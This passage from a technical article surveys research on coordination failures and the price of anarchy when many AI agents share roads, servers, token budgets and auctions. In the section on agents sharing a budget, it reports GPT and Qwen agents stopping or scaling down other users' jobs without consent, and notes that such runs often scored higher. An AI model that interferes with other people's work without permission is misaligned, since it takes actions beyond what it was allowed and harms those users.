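An even split is the only equilibrium without randomisation, and it is also the optimum. The warned agents took 1.58 times as long as they would have with an even split (95/60). This ratio is above the large-population limit of 4/3 but below the finite-game limit of 5/2. It would have been below 5/2 however the agents chose, because even putting everyone on one road gives a ratio of only 1.67.

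The 100-job example's calculation for many small jobs gives a tighter limit. Each agent adds 1.6 minutes to its road, so the average at any equilibrium is at most 4/3 · (60 + 1.6), or about 82 minutes. The same limit holds for agents without regret. The warned agents and those without a report both averaged well above it, so they must have had substantial regret.

Suppose an agent is on a road with n users. Its trip takes 20 + 1.6n minutes, and the other road would have taken 20 + 1.6(51 − n) minutes. The two times always add up to 121.6 minutes, so whichever road was better for the agent over a whole run would have averaged at most 60.8 minutes. Any average time above that is regret.

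In the oscillating runs, each road was crowded about half the time, so an agent that stayed on either one would have averaged about 60.8 minutes. The agents actually averaged 96.4, so their regret was about 36 minutes. In the frozen runs, the avoided road would have taken about 25 minutes every day, so regret was about 70. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, for example, an agent on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could have saved 69 if it alone had switched.

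With this much regret, the bound is almost useless. The version for finite games allows an average of 5/2 · 60 + 3/2 · 70 = 255 minutes in the frozen runs and 204 in the oscillating ones. The tighter version allows about 175 and 130. All four limits are above 100 minutes, the highest average that any arrangement can produce.

A bound calculated for this game is more informative than the general one. The average time is at most 60.8 minutes plus the average regret, so agents with no regret would average within about 1% of the optimal time, even if they were completely selfish. Nearly all of the 35-minute loss therefore comes from agents failing to act in their own interest.

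*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) suggests that agents may eventually correct such mistakes. It proves that agents that update their beliefs sensibly and learn to respond to them end up close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games. But a bound for single rounds does not necessarily cover an equilibrium of the repeated game. And 100 rounds were not enough for the warned GPT agents to correct their mistakes.

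### Feedback, newer models and people

Missing information explains only part of the problem. When the researchers added both roads' travel times to the warning, the average travel time fell from 95 to 86 minutes, but on average only 13% of agents took the road that had been less crowded. In groups of 20 warned agents, those that took the nearly empty road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day.

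Replacing the warning with travel times halfway through a run did help, but not on the first day. Almost every agent switched to the empty road that day, so the average travel time was still 94 to 100 minutes. A few rounds later it had fallen to about 70.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents received travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. Agents that see travel times favour the emptier road, and a few warned agents offset this.

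Ezaki and colleagues also tried other models and settings with 50 agents. The table gives averages over five runs, in minutes.

| Model | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
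| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |

Reasoning largely fixed the problem in GPT-5.4-mini. It made the problem worse in GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, where the tip alone was enough to make agents crowd onto one road. A better model does not necessarily have lower regret when grouped with copies of itself.

Other experiments had similar results. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports that *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that groups of language models competing for limited capacity coordinated worse than suitably tuned random agents, and that larger models overloaded the resource more often. Those groups had only three or four agents, and the experiments varied prompts along with model size.

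Some models can beat equilibrium in pairs, as Yao and colleagues' cooperative bidders did. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told thirteen models only that they were playing copies of themselves, and did not let them communicate. In two-player games, two leading models consistently beat the Nash equilibrium. Results were much worse in team games with four or more agents, especially when there were many options.

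People handled the two-road choice well. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 participants play 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus that rose as a participant's own travel time fell. Participants averaged about 62 minutes both with travel times and with the warning, the same as if everyone had flipped a coin. GPT agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents had no financial incentive and, unlike the people, were instructed to anticipate others' reactions.

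The researchers then mixed people and warned GPT-5.4-mini agents in 24 further groups of 20:

| AI agents in the group | Average minutes, everyone | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The people learned to use the road that the agents avoided, and chose it 91% of the time when the group included 15 agents. If all 15 agents take one road, the group's average travel time is lowest, at 70 minutes, when the five people take the other. The actual average was 71. The group's ratio to the optimum was 1.18, within every bound, but anyone who had delegated the commute to an agent would have travelled almost twice as long as those who drove themselves.

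### Agents that share a budget

In the road game, each agent chooses between two options once a day. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents with tools, long tasks and users who want different things. It compares three formations: a coordinator, which is a single agent that serves all the users; a team, in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other; and a silent team, in which they can't.

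In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers ask for jobs to run overnight on a shared token budget that is too small for all of them. In one scenario, for instance, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. Agents can start, scale and stop jobs. The users describe their deadlines and what happens if they miss them, but nobody gives the agents a common ranking. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible. Averaged over 25 scenarios, two Anthropic models scored as follows:

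| Formation | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

The coordinator receives every user's request and has no rivals, but with Opus 5 it still loses 36% of the achievable value. Most of this loss is probably due to poor planning, although the coordinator also has to infer how much each job is worth. The team achieves 47% (30/64) of the value that the coordinator does, and the silent team achieves 11%. These percentages are a better measure of how much value is lost by using separate agents than the team's distance from the optimum, because that distance includes mistakes that a single agent also makes.

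Part of the team's loss came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 users, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. An agent that never starts a job passes up a gain for its own user if there is budget left, but loses nothing if others have already spent it. The first step of the smoothness proof assumes that agents do not pass up such gains. Paliskara and colleagues also linked low scores to late starts and, above all, to tokens spent on work that was never finished.

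GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Congestion games don't allow this kind of interference, because an agent can make a resource slower for others but can't change their choices. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because some agent was setting priorities.

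The researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator, but those with 16 did not.

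A second environment suggests that the priority ranking matters more than the lead. Four users want their code changes merged before a release, but there isn't enough time to test them all. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for coordinators. Teams reached 97% when every agent knew the ranking and a lead dropped the lowest-priority change. Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the ranking but had no lead.

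With the shared token budget, both kinds of team fell below the 1/2 guaranteed for valid utility games. This does not contradict the theorem, because nobody has shown that any of these environments is a smooth game. The game with a shared budget is probably not a valid utility game, since a low-value job can use tokens that a valuable one needed and reduce the total. Spending early in the night also limits what agents can do later, but the theorem treats each round as a separate game.

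### Agents that have the facts and do not act

In another environment, between 17 and 52 agents each represent a caller to a fully booked clinic. For an urgent patient to be seen in time, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find the displaced patient another slot. The researchers counted a case as a success only if both happened. In half of the scenarios, the facts that show the urgency arrive over several calls, so different agents may hold different facts.

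In those scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. The teams often failed even though they had the information they needed. For 80% of the patients they missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, and for 57%, the agent handling the patient had them at its last action. Missing information was a bigger obstacle for Sonnet 5, since a single agent had all the facts at some point in only 47% of missed cases.

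An agent that has the facts but does not use them is not at a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Opus 5 agents may instead have been giving weight to the patient who would lose a slot, since they often booked the urgent patient on a later day rather than move a routine appointment. A bound can sometimes allow for that kind of altruism, but not for a failure to act on known facts.

Better instructions removed most of the loss. The researchers told agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both final rates were higher than their coordinators'. More communication did not help Opus 5, whose teams succeeded 70% of the time when they could send messages and 81% when they shared patient notes but could not send messages.

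In a fourth environment, personal assistants place a shared food order or book a trip, and one user has a special request. In 94–99% of the runs in which a team placed an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the message was in that agent's context at the time in only 47–67% of them, because an agent could finish the order before reading its new messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its new messages. With Opus 5, teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. The check can't remove the whole loss, because teams honoured the request only 56–68% of the time even when it was in the agent's context.

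## What changes when the agents share one model?

Copies of one model may choose alike even when their tasks are unrelated. The bound for learners still holds in that case, as long as their regret is low. But copies that receive identical inputs also choose each option with identical probabilities, so they split between server A and server B only by chance. Copies also share a policy, the rule that turns what an agent sees into a choice, so a developer who updates it changes every copy at once. An equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent changing alone, so such an update could still bring gains.

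### A server that recovers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, whose shared warning made agents crowd onto one road, also ran an experiment with servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Each of 16 agents had one job to finish within four rounds and was told to complete its own job. In each round, an agent could request server A, request server B or wait. Server A was down for the first two rounds and then took six jobs per round, while B always took two. A server with too many requests picked among them at random and rejected the rest. The agents saw a capacity report that was two rounds old, so in the last two rounds it still listed A as down.

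To use server A's capacity well, a group has to discover that A has recovered and then spread its requests over both servers.

To test whether agents would discover that A had recovered, code sent every job to B for two rounds and then let the 12 remaining agents choose. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the rules, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 choices. When a 69-word note explained that A could start out unavailable and later recover, the result depended on the report the agents saw. Haiku chose A 99% of the time and Luna 58% with a detailed report that labelled its readings as delayed, compared with about 1% for both with a more compact report.

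In another test, code made one job succeed on A in the third round. The other nine agents had all read the note. Learning of this success raised the share of them choosing A by 75 percentage points for Haiku and 69 for Luna. Missed deadlines fell from 30% to 19% for Haiku and from 34% to 14% for Luna.

**Spreading demand.** In the last round, the two servers could complete eight of the nine remaining jobs. The researchers tested five models on this round, with 24 groups per model. After learning of the success, four models each sent at least 212 of their 216 requests to server A and completed about six jobs per group. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent 147 requests to the smaller server B and completed 4.9 jobs per group.

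### Nine agents and eight places

If seven agents choose A and two choose B, eight jobs finish, which is optimal, and no agent can gain by switching. Each agent on A succeeds with probability 6/7 and would succeed with probability 2/3 on B, while the two agents on B are certain to succeed. In any other split, some agent would gain by moving. With eight agents on A, for example, one of them could raise its chance from 3/4 to 1 by joining the single agent on B. The 7:2 split is therefore the only equilibrium without waiting or randomisation, though any two of the agents can be the ones on B.

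When all nine choose A, each succeeds with probability 2/3 but would be certain to succeed on B. The group loses two jobs because it fails to reach an equilibrium, so this loss is not a price of anarchy. The general bound would not reveal the problem, because Vetta's theorem guarantees only half the optimum for servers like these, or four jobs, and the agents complete six.

The agents did not know that nine of them remained, but this does not explain their choice, because an agent that expects all the others to choose A should choose B however many there are. When the researchers showed the agents this number, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's average did not change.

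Agents with identical prompts cannot assign themselves the roles in a 7:2 split, so the best they can do is choose A independently with the same well-chosen probability.

| How the nine agents choose | Expected jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Assigned roles, seven on A and two on B | 8 |
| Independently, A with probability 0.74 (best shared probability) | 7.40 |
| Independently, A with probability 0.81 (equilibrium) | 7.29 |
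| All on A | 6 |

The lack of separate roles costs 0.6 jobs and selfishness only another 0.1. The remaining 1.3 are lost because the agents do not randomise.

*Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) defines a price of anarchy for such groups, which compares the worst equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy with the best shared strategy. Here it is 7.40/7.29, or about 1.02. This measure leaves out the loss from agents being unable to take different roles, which can be much larger. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) studies searchers who each open one box and split the prize if several pick the right one. If many searchers choose at random among an equal number of equally likely boxes, they leave about 37% of the boxes unopened, which is also the share of servers left idle in the earlier queueing example. A planner could send one searcher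 to each box.

Crowding onto A does no harm if A can handle the jobs in time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round, Haiku's agents still all chose A but completed as many jobs as possible. But when A could take only three jobs, telling Luna's agents about the success on A lowered completions from 4.7 to 3.75, out of a possible five.

### The same numbers, grouped differently

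To test the effect of identical inputs, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. They gave the nine agents in a group either one common number or nine different ones, using the same 24 numbers in both conditions. Every agent knew about the success on A. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | One common number | Different numbers |
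|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A with common numbers as with different ones (160 and 158 of 216), so the improvement came from how each group split its requests. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually did when it was higher. Different numbers therefore divided a group between the servers, while a common number tended to send the whole group to the same one. Seven of Sol's 24 groups with a common number sent most of their jobs to B and completed only two to four. Shared randomness does not by itself make copies choose differently, because they all see the same value (*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, 2026).

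Without a number, Sol's choices did not vary, so they were not correlated in the usual sense. The researchers could closely predict average completions by treating each agent's choice as an independent draw from the same probabilities. An operator who tests only for correlation between agents could therefore miss the problem.

The same pattern appears when agents have a common goal. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four copies of a model to get as close as possible to one-third of the group participating. The loss was the squared distance from that target. If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than this when each agent had its own random number or identifier. When all four saw the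 same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous and the loss rose to about 0.2, which is worse than the 0.11 that results if nobody participates.

Telling agents to choose randomly and independently did not solve the problem, since 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Different identifiers were not always enough either. Some common types of identifier begin with their creation time, so those made in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Agents with such identifiers participated more than 90% of the time.

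### Do more capable models do worse together?

Several experiments use the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur named after a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't too crowded. Each agent gains by going if there is room and by staying away if there isn't. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports that with four agents and room for two, groups of larger models exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that each flipped a coin would have exceeded it in 31% of rounds.

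The study explains the danger of similar reasoning with a formula. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and any two requests have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

N · p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 100 agents, a correlation of 0.05 makes the variance about six times as large as it would be if they chose independently. But correlation does not explain all the overloads in the experiments. Three agents with optimistic prompts overloaded a single place in 89% of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated, because they made too many requests. Cautious prompts reduced this to 25%. Because prompts had such a strong effect, the comparison between large and small models, which did not fully control for them, is weak evidence about capability.

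Chong and colleagues varied the mix of models in a minority game, where an odd number of agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Winners score 1 and losers −1. With 11 agents, at most five can win, so the best possible average score is −0.09. Agents that choose by coin flip average about −0.25.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, of 11 | Their average score | Average score of the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents |
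|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

A single agent with the stronger model had a small advantage, though it was within the range of chance. When six agents had the stronger model, they lost heavily to the weaker agents because the six tended to choose the same side. In a group made up entirely of the stronger model, the agents did worse than they would have by flipping coins. These results come from one pair of models, with at most three runs for each mix.

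*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* reports contrasting results from games in which two copies of a model scored higher if they chose different options. Two leading models came close to the best possible score, while several smaller ones came close to the worst. The copies were labelled Player 1 and Player 2, which probably helped the leading models take different roles. With fully identical prompts, two copies choosing between two options would differ at most half the time. The study did not test the two leading models in larger teams. In congestion games between teams, only a few of the smaller models beat equilibrium with two options, and the best of them fell slightly below it with three.

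More reasoning did not help Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 in the server experiment, where both crowded onto A as completely as Haiku did. Capability seems to help when the prompt gives each copy something different to reason about. Otherwise, copies of a stronger model can reach the same answer more reliably.

### Does mixing models help?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name something, such as a city or a colour, that another player would not name. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, while the average over all pairs of models was 8%. People matched 4% of the time. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

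*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* is less favourable to mixing models. It studies seven agents that run very small language models and compete for between one and six places. It finds that model diversity and learning increase overloads when there are places for fewer than about half the agents, but bring overloads close to zero when there is more room. It recommends identical, simple agents when capacity is scarce.

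That advice depends on the baseline. The simple agents in the study choose independently with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, while the others do not know the capacity. The comparison therefore supports choosing at random with the right probability, not using copies of one model. Among agents that learned, identical ones overloaded a scarce resource more often than diverse ones. All seven identical learners can move together, whereas diverse learners that could sense each other's groups usually split into factions of three, three and one.

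Mixing models may achieve little if they follow the same rule. In the participation task, Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in more than 90% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. An operator should therefore check whether models respond differently to the inputs they will share, even when the models come from different developers.

### When private randomness is enough

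Private randomness works best in large groups. Suppose 900 agents share servers with capacities of 600 and 200. If each agent chooses the larger server with probability 0.72, both servers will almost always be full, because there are 100 more agents than places and the random fluctuations are small by comparison. With nine agents and capacities of 6 and 2, even the best probability leaves an average of 0.6 places empty.

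The agents also have to use their random numbers, and Haiku and Luna mostly ignored them. Ezaki and colleagues then told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs (slightly above 7.40 because of the numbers drawn). A partial rule left agents with higher numbers free to choose. It raised Haiku's completions from 6 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also chose B. Having ordinary code draw the number and make the choice is probably safer.

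Other ways to add randomness have limited effects. Ballestero and colleagues raised the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, but copies of a model still gave matching answers more often than people did. Asking each model to list 100 answers and then pick one at random reduced agreement between copies from 26% to 12%.

The right amount of randomness can also depend on how many agents use the model. In the minority game, giving agents private numbers did not restore the stronger model's advantage, and few choices followed the numbers. Chong and colleagues' formula for large groups implies that the stronger agents would need to replace about 56% of their choices with coin flips if they made up three of the 11 agents, and about 86% if they made up six. A fixed rate of randomisation only raises the number of stronger agents at which they start to lose.

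Separate roles can do better than random numbers because they can produce an exact split, but just numbering the agents may not produce the right split. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered the four copies in the participation task, Sol's agents 1 to 4 participated 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of the time. The agents took different roles, but their average of 57% was far above the target. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents work out a division of labour from the situation they all observe, so that each knows its part without having to predict what the others will do.

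### Training one policy for the group

A developer who controls every copy can train the shared policy on the group's results, so that all the copies have a common goal. In the original example with 100 jobs, a constant server A and a shared server B, suppose every copy chooses B with the same probability. If training rewards each choice only for reducing that agent's own waiting time and treats the other copies as fixed, all the jobs end up on B and the total is 100 seconds, the same as with selfish agents. If training instead rewards every choice for reducing the total, the probability settles at one half and the expected total is 75.25 seconds, close to the planner's total of 75.

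The developer could also compare complete versions of the policy by the average wait of the agents using them, and would get the same result, because the average wait is the total divided by 100. The result depends on whether training takes into account that all the copies change together.

Agents that share a policy can still settle on one that is not the best for them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that if all agents receive the same payoff, any shared policy that small changes cannot improve is a Nash equilibrium. No agent can then do better by changing alone, but several agents may do better by changing in different ways. Suppose two agents each have one job to send to server A or server B, and each server can complete only one job. If both agents choose by flipping a coin, they complete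 1.5 jobs on average, and neither can raise this by changing alone. If one always used A and the other always used B, they would complete both jobs.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the loss from forcing all agents to use one policy can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, suppose ten agents succeed only if agents 1 to 5 choose A and agents 6 to 10 choose B. If they run copies of one policy that doesn't receive the agent's number as input, they succeed on average at most once in 1,024 attempts. If each copy does receive its agent's number, the shared policy can learn to succeed every time.

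Training for the group works only while users accept the policy. In the example with 100 jobs, copies that follow it wait about 0.75 seconds on average, but a user who overrides it and always chooses B waits about 0.5. Competition between developers also brings back part of the loss. If two developers each trained a policy for half of the jobs, the total wait would be 77.8 seconds, as with the two competing route planners described earlier.

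## Which allocation rules limit the loss?

An operator often cannot train the agents that use its servers, but it controls how the servers treat them. Spare capacity for queues, a team lead and distinct random numbers each remove part of the loss. The operator can also change the rule that determines whose job a server runs first, or what an agent pays. Servers, like agents, may have limited information. A server has a record of the jobs it has received, but often no information about what is waiting elsewhere, how many agents will come or how long a job will run.

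### Servers that order their own jobs

A coordination mechanism is a set of scheduling rules, one for each server. The operator announces the rules, and each agent then chooses a server. *Decentralized utilitarian mechanisms for scheduling games* (Cole, Correa and colleagues, 2015) studies mechanisms without payments in which each server's rule depends only on the jobs on that server, so a rule influences agents only through their waiting times. A job may take longer on one server than on another, and its cost is the time until it finishes.

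The ratios below divide the total cost at the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost a planner could achieve by choosing both the servers and the order of the jobs. The loss therefore includes any time the rule itself wastes.

| Rule on each server | Does the server need job lengths? | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | yes | 4 |
| All jobs share the server's time equally | no | 2.5 |
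| Random order, with odds that depend on job lengths | yes | at most 2.13 |

If some jobs matter more than others, the total counts each job's time in proportion to its weight. Sharing the server's time in proportion to the weights then guarantees a bound of 2.618, and the other two rules keep their guarantees if they take the weights into account.

Shortest-first produces the lowest total for any given assignment of jobs to servers, but it has the worst guarantee in the table. Cole and colleagues proved that no rule that runs jobs one at a time in a fixed order can have a better guarantee. Equal sharing finishes almost every job later than shortest-first would, but it gives agents better incentives when they choose a server.

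Suppose one job can run only on server A, where it takes 20 seconds. A second job takes 10 seconds on A or 12 on B. If A runs the shortest job first, the second job goes there and finishes after 10 seconds. The first job finishes after 30, so the finishing times add up to 40 seconds. If A instead splits its time equally between jobs, the second job would run at half speed there and take 20 seconds, so it goes to B. The total is then 12 + 20 = 32 seconds, the lowest possible.

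Sharing would have delayed the second job by an extra 10 seconds on A, the same delay that the second job causes the first under shortest-first. Cole and colleagues show that, in general, a job under equal sharing waits as long as it would under shortest-first, plus the total delay it would have caused the longer jobs on its server.

Equal sharing can also do worse than shortest-first. The table shows what happens in the example when more 20-second jobs can run only on A.

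| 20-second jobs on A | Optimum, total seconds | Shortest first | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 2 | 72 | 90 | 92 |
| 3 | 132 | 160 | 192 |

The flexible job still chooses A under shortest-first and B under equal sharing. But under equal sharing the long jobs slow each other down and all finish at the end. If most jobs have no real choice of server, shortest-first is probably the better rule, despite its weaker guarantee.

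The proof of the 2.5 is nearly the same as the proof of 5/2 for congestion games. Cut every job into thin slices of running time, and consider the slices at one depth, such as the third second of each job. If z jobs on a server are long enough to have such a slice, equal sharing makes each of them wait for all z slices, which contributes z² to the total. In the optimal schedule, which runs the shortest job first, y such jobs contribute 1 + 2 + … + y, or y(y + 1)/2. An agent that switches to its optimal server waits for at most z + 1 slices at each depth. For whole numbers,

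y(z + 1) ≤ 5/3 · y(y + 1)/2 + 1/3 · z²,

so λ is 5/3, μ is 1/3 and the bound is again 5/2. For shortest-first, the numbers are 2 and 1/2, which give 4.

These bounds come from smoothness arguments, so they also cover agents that learn with low regret. The inequality for equal sharing holds even if y and z count different sets of jobs, so by the extension theorem the bound of 2.5 still applies when job lengths are private, as long as they are independent. But the agents have to know, or learn from experience, which server would finish their own job sooner.

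### When a server does not know how long a job will take

When a server runs a language model, the length of an answer usually isn't known in advance. Agents could report it, but under shortest-first an agent gains by understating the length. Equal sharing avoids both problems because it doesn't use the lengths.

In *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games*, Cohen, Dürr and Nguyen Kim studied how much this ignorance worsens the outcome when the social cost is the time at which the last job finishes. When a job's length can vary arbitrarily between servers, the worst-case ratio for equal sharing grows in proportion to the number of servers. The ratio for shortest-first grows at the same rate, even though that rule uses the lengths, and the ratio for longest-first is unbounded. A server can do much better only if it also has information about how long its jobs would have taken on other servers. Cole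 and colleagues cite rules of this kind whose ratio grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers.

Lengths are more useful when all servers are identical. With ten servers, longest-first guarantees a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.9 for equal sharing.

Equal sharing also guarantees that agents reach an equilibrium if they switch servers one at a time whenever they gain. A server that doesn't know job lengths could instead run its jobs in a uniformly random order, but this rule does not guarantee an equilibrium will be reached. Cohen and colleagues give an example with four jobs and three servers where agents keep switching to their own advantage and return to their starting assignment.

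### Forecasting the number of users

A server's total cost may also jump at a certain number of users, for example when it needs another machine. Suppose each server's total cost can rise with its number of users in any way, and a rule sets how much each user pays. If the rule doesn't depend on the total number of users in the system, its worst-case ratio for n users grows at least in proportion to √n.

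*Improved Price of Anarchy via Predictions* (Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule that uses a forecast of the number of users. The price of anarchy is at most 4 if the forecast is right and at most 4(δ + 1) if it is off by δ users. It never exceeds 4n, however wrong the forecast is.

A simpler rule would compute the best arrangement for the forecast and charge a prohibitive penalty to anyone who departs from it. Suppose the forecast is 100 users. Server A costs 1 in total for up to 99 users and 10,000 for more, while server B costs 100 in total for any number. The best arrangement puts all 100 users on B. If only 99 come, they could all use A at a total cost of 1, but the penalty keeps them on B at a total cost of 100.

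Gkatzelis and colleagues instead plan as if users arrived one at a time and nobody knew how many would follow. In the example, their plan puts the first 99 users on A and the next one on B, for a total cost of 101. Such a plan always costs less than four times the optimum. Earlier users never have to move when more arrive, so the plan still works well if fewer users come than expected. Each user beyond a server's planned number pays a penalty slightly above the cost of the whole plan.

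If 99 users come, they all use A at a cost of 1. If 120 come, 20 of them incur a penalty of about 101 each. The total cost, including penalties, is then about 2,121, and the optimum is 100. The ratio of 21 is well within the guarantee of 84 but still large. In this example, forecasting too many users is much safer than forecasting too few, although the theorem gives the same guarantee for both errors.

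The guarantee depends on how many users the forecast is off by, not on the percentage error, so a 1% error gives a bound of 8 for 100 users but 404 for 10,000. The theorem also applies only if agents reach an equilibrium in which none of them randomises, so it does not cover learning agents in general.

### Prices and rewards

The textbook remedy for congestion is to charge each agent for the delay it causes others. In the original example with 100 jobs, this charge makes the shared server B about twice as costly to use, so the agents split evenly between the servers, which is optimal. To set the charge, the operator must know how delay depends on load and how agents trade money against time.

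*From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) considers a planner who sees only aggregate data on drivers' choices. The planner can still steer drivers towards the long-run optimum by adjusting prices over time in response to that data. Charging for the exact delays in each period would require more information, but might not lead to the optimum from every starting point.

*Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (Smith, Dong and Yang, 2025) simulates a market for computing power with a published price. Sixty bots each request between 0 and 1 units, and the capacity is 20. The price rises when total requests exceed capacity and falls when they are below it. Bots that weighed their own benefit against the price exceeded capacity throughout the last quarter of each run. "Shaped" bots, whose objectives the researchers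 had rewritten to include an energy cost and a benefit that levels off, stayed within capacity.

This is weak evidence against using prices alone. The price keeps rising as long as requests exceed capacity, so it must still have been rising when the runs ended after 500 steps. The shaped bots also came much closer to the best possible welfare, but that comparison measures welfare with the shaped objective, which the other bots were not pursuing. The paper's table and text give different figures for the gap. The method also requires an operator that can rewrite the agents' objectives, and agents that adjust in small, damped steps. The bots followed simple formulas, so the result provides little evidence about language models.

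A designer who sets the agents' rewards may also have to account for agents that cannot see each other. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, computed the best rewards for any pattern of who sees whom. If each additional agent on a resource adds at least as much value as the previous one, the best design rewards every agent as if it were alone there, so the agents need no information about each other. If a second agent adds nothing, as when two drones watch the same site, no reward design can guarantee more than half the optimum once even one agent can't see another. Rewarding each agent for the value it adds, given the choices it can see, guarantees that half if at least one agent in every pair sees the other. These guarantees assume that the agents pursue the assigned rewards and reach an equilibrium in which none of them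 randomises.

### Auctioning single prompts

A platform that receives a user's prompt may not know which of many AI agents would answer it best at the lowest cost, but it can let them bid for the prompt. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest such auction, in which the highest bidder gets the prompt and pays its own bid. A prompt's value to an agent is the reward the agent expects for its answer minus the cost of producing that answer.

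An agent makes no profit if it bids its full value, so it bids less, and an agent with a lower value may win. If one agent values a prompt at 10 cents and bids 6, and another values it at 8 and bids 7, the second wins and 2 cents of value are lost. Earlier work showed that equilibrium welfare is at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the optimum. This holds even if the agents' values are correlated. If the values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or 86.5%. Trivedi and colleagues proved that this higher guarantee weakens gradually when the values are only nearly independent given the prompt.

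They also showed that close competition improves the guarantee. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the average best value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and therefore the winner's value, at or above that level. The auction also achieves at least 63% of whatever value lies above it. Together this gives

α + (1 − 1/e)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e,

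which is 82% when α is one half. The result is sensitive to exceptions. If two agents reach 90% of the average best value on only 90% of prompts, the guarantee is back at 63%. With four such agents it is 74%, and with 16 it is 84%.

A platform can create this competition by entering its own model, announcing the model's value for each prompt and bidding that amount. If the platform's model is worth 80% as much as the best one on average, the guarantee is about 93%.

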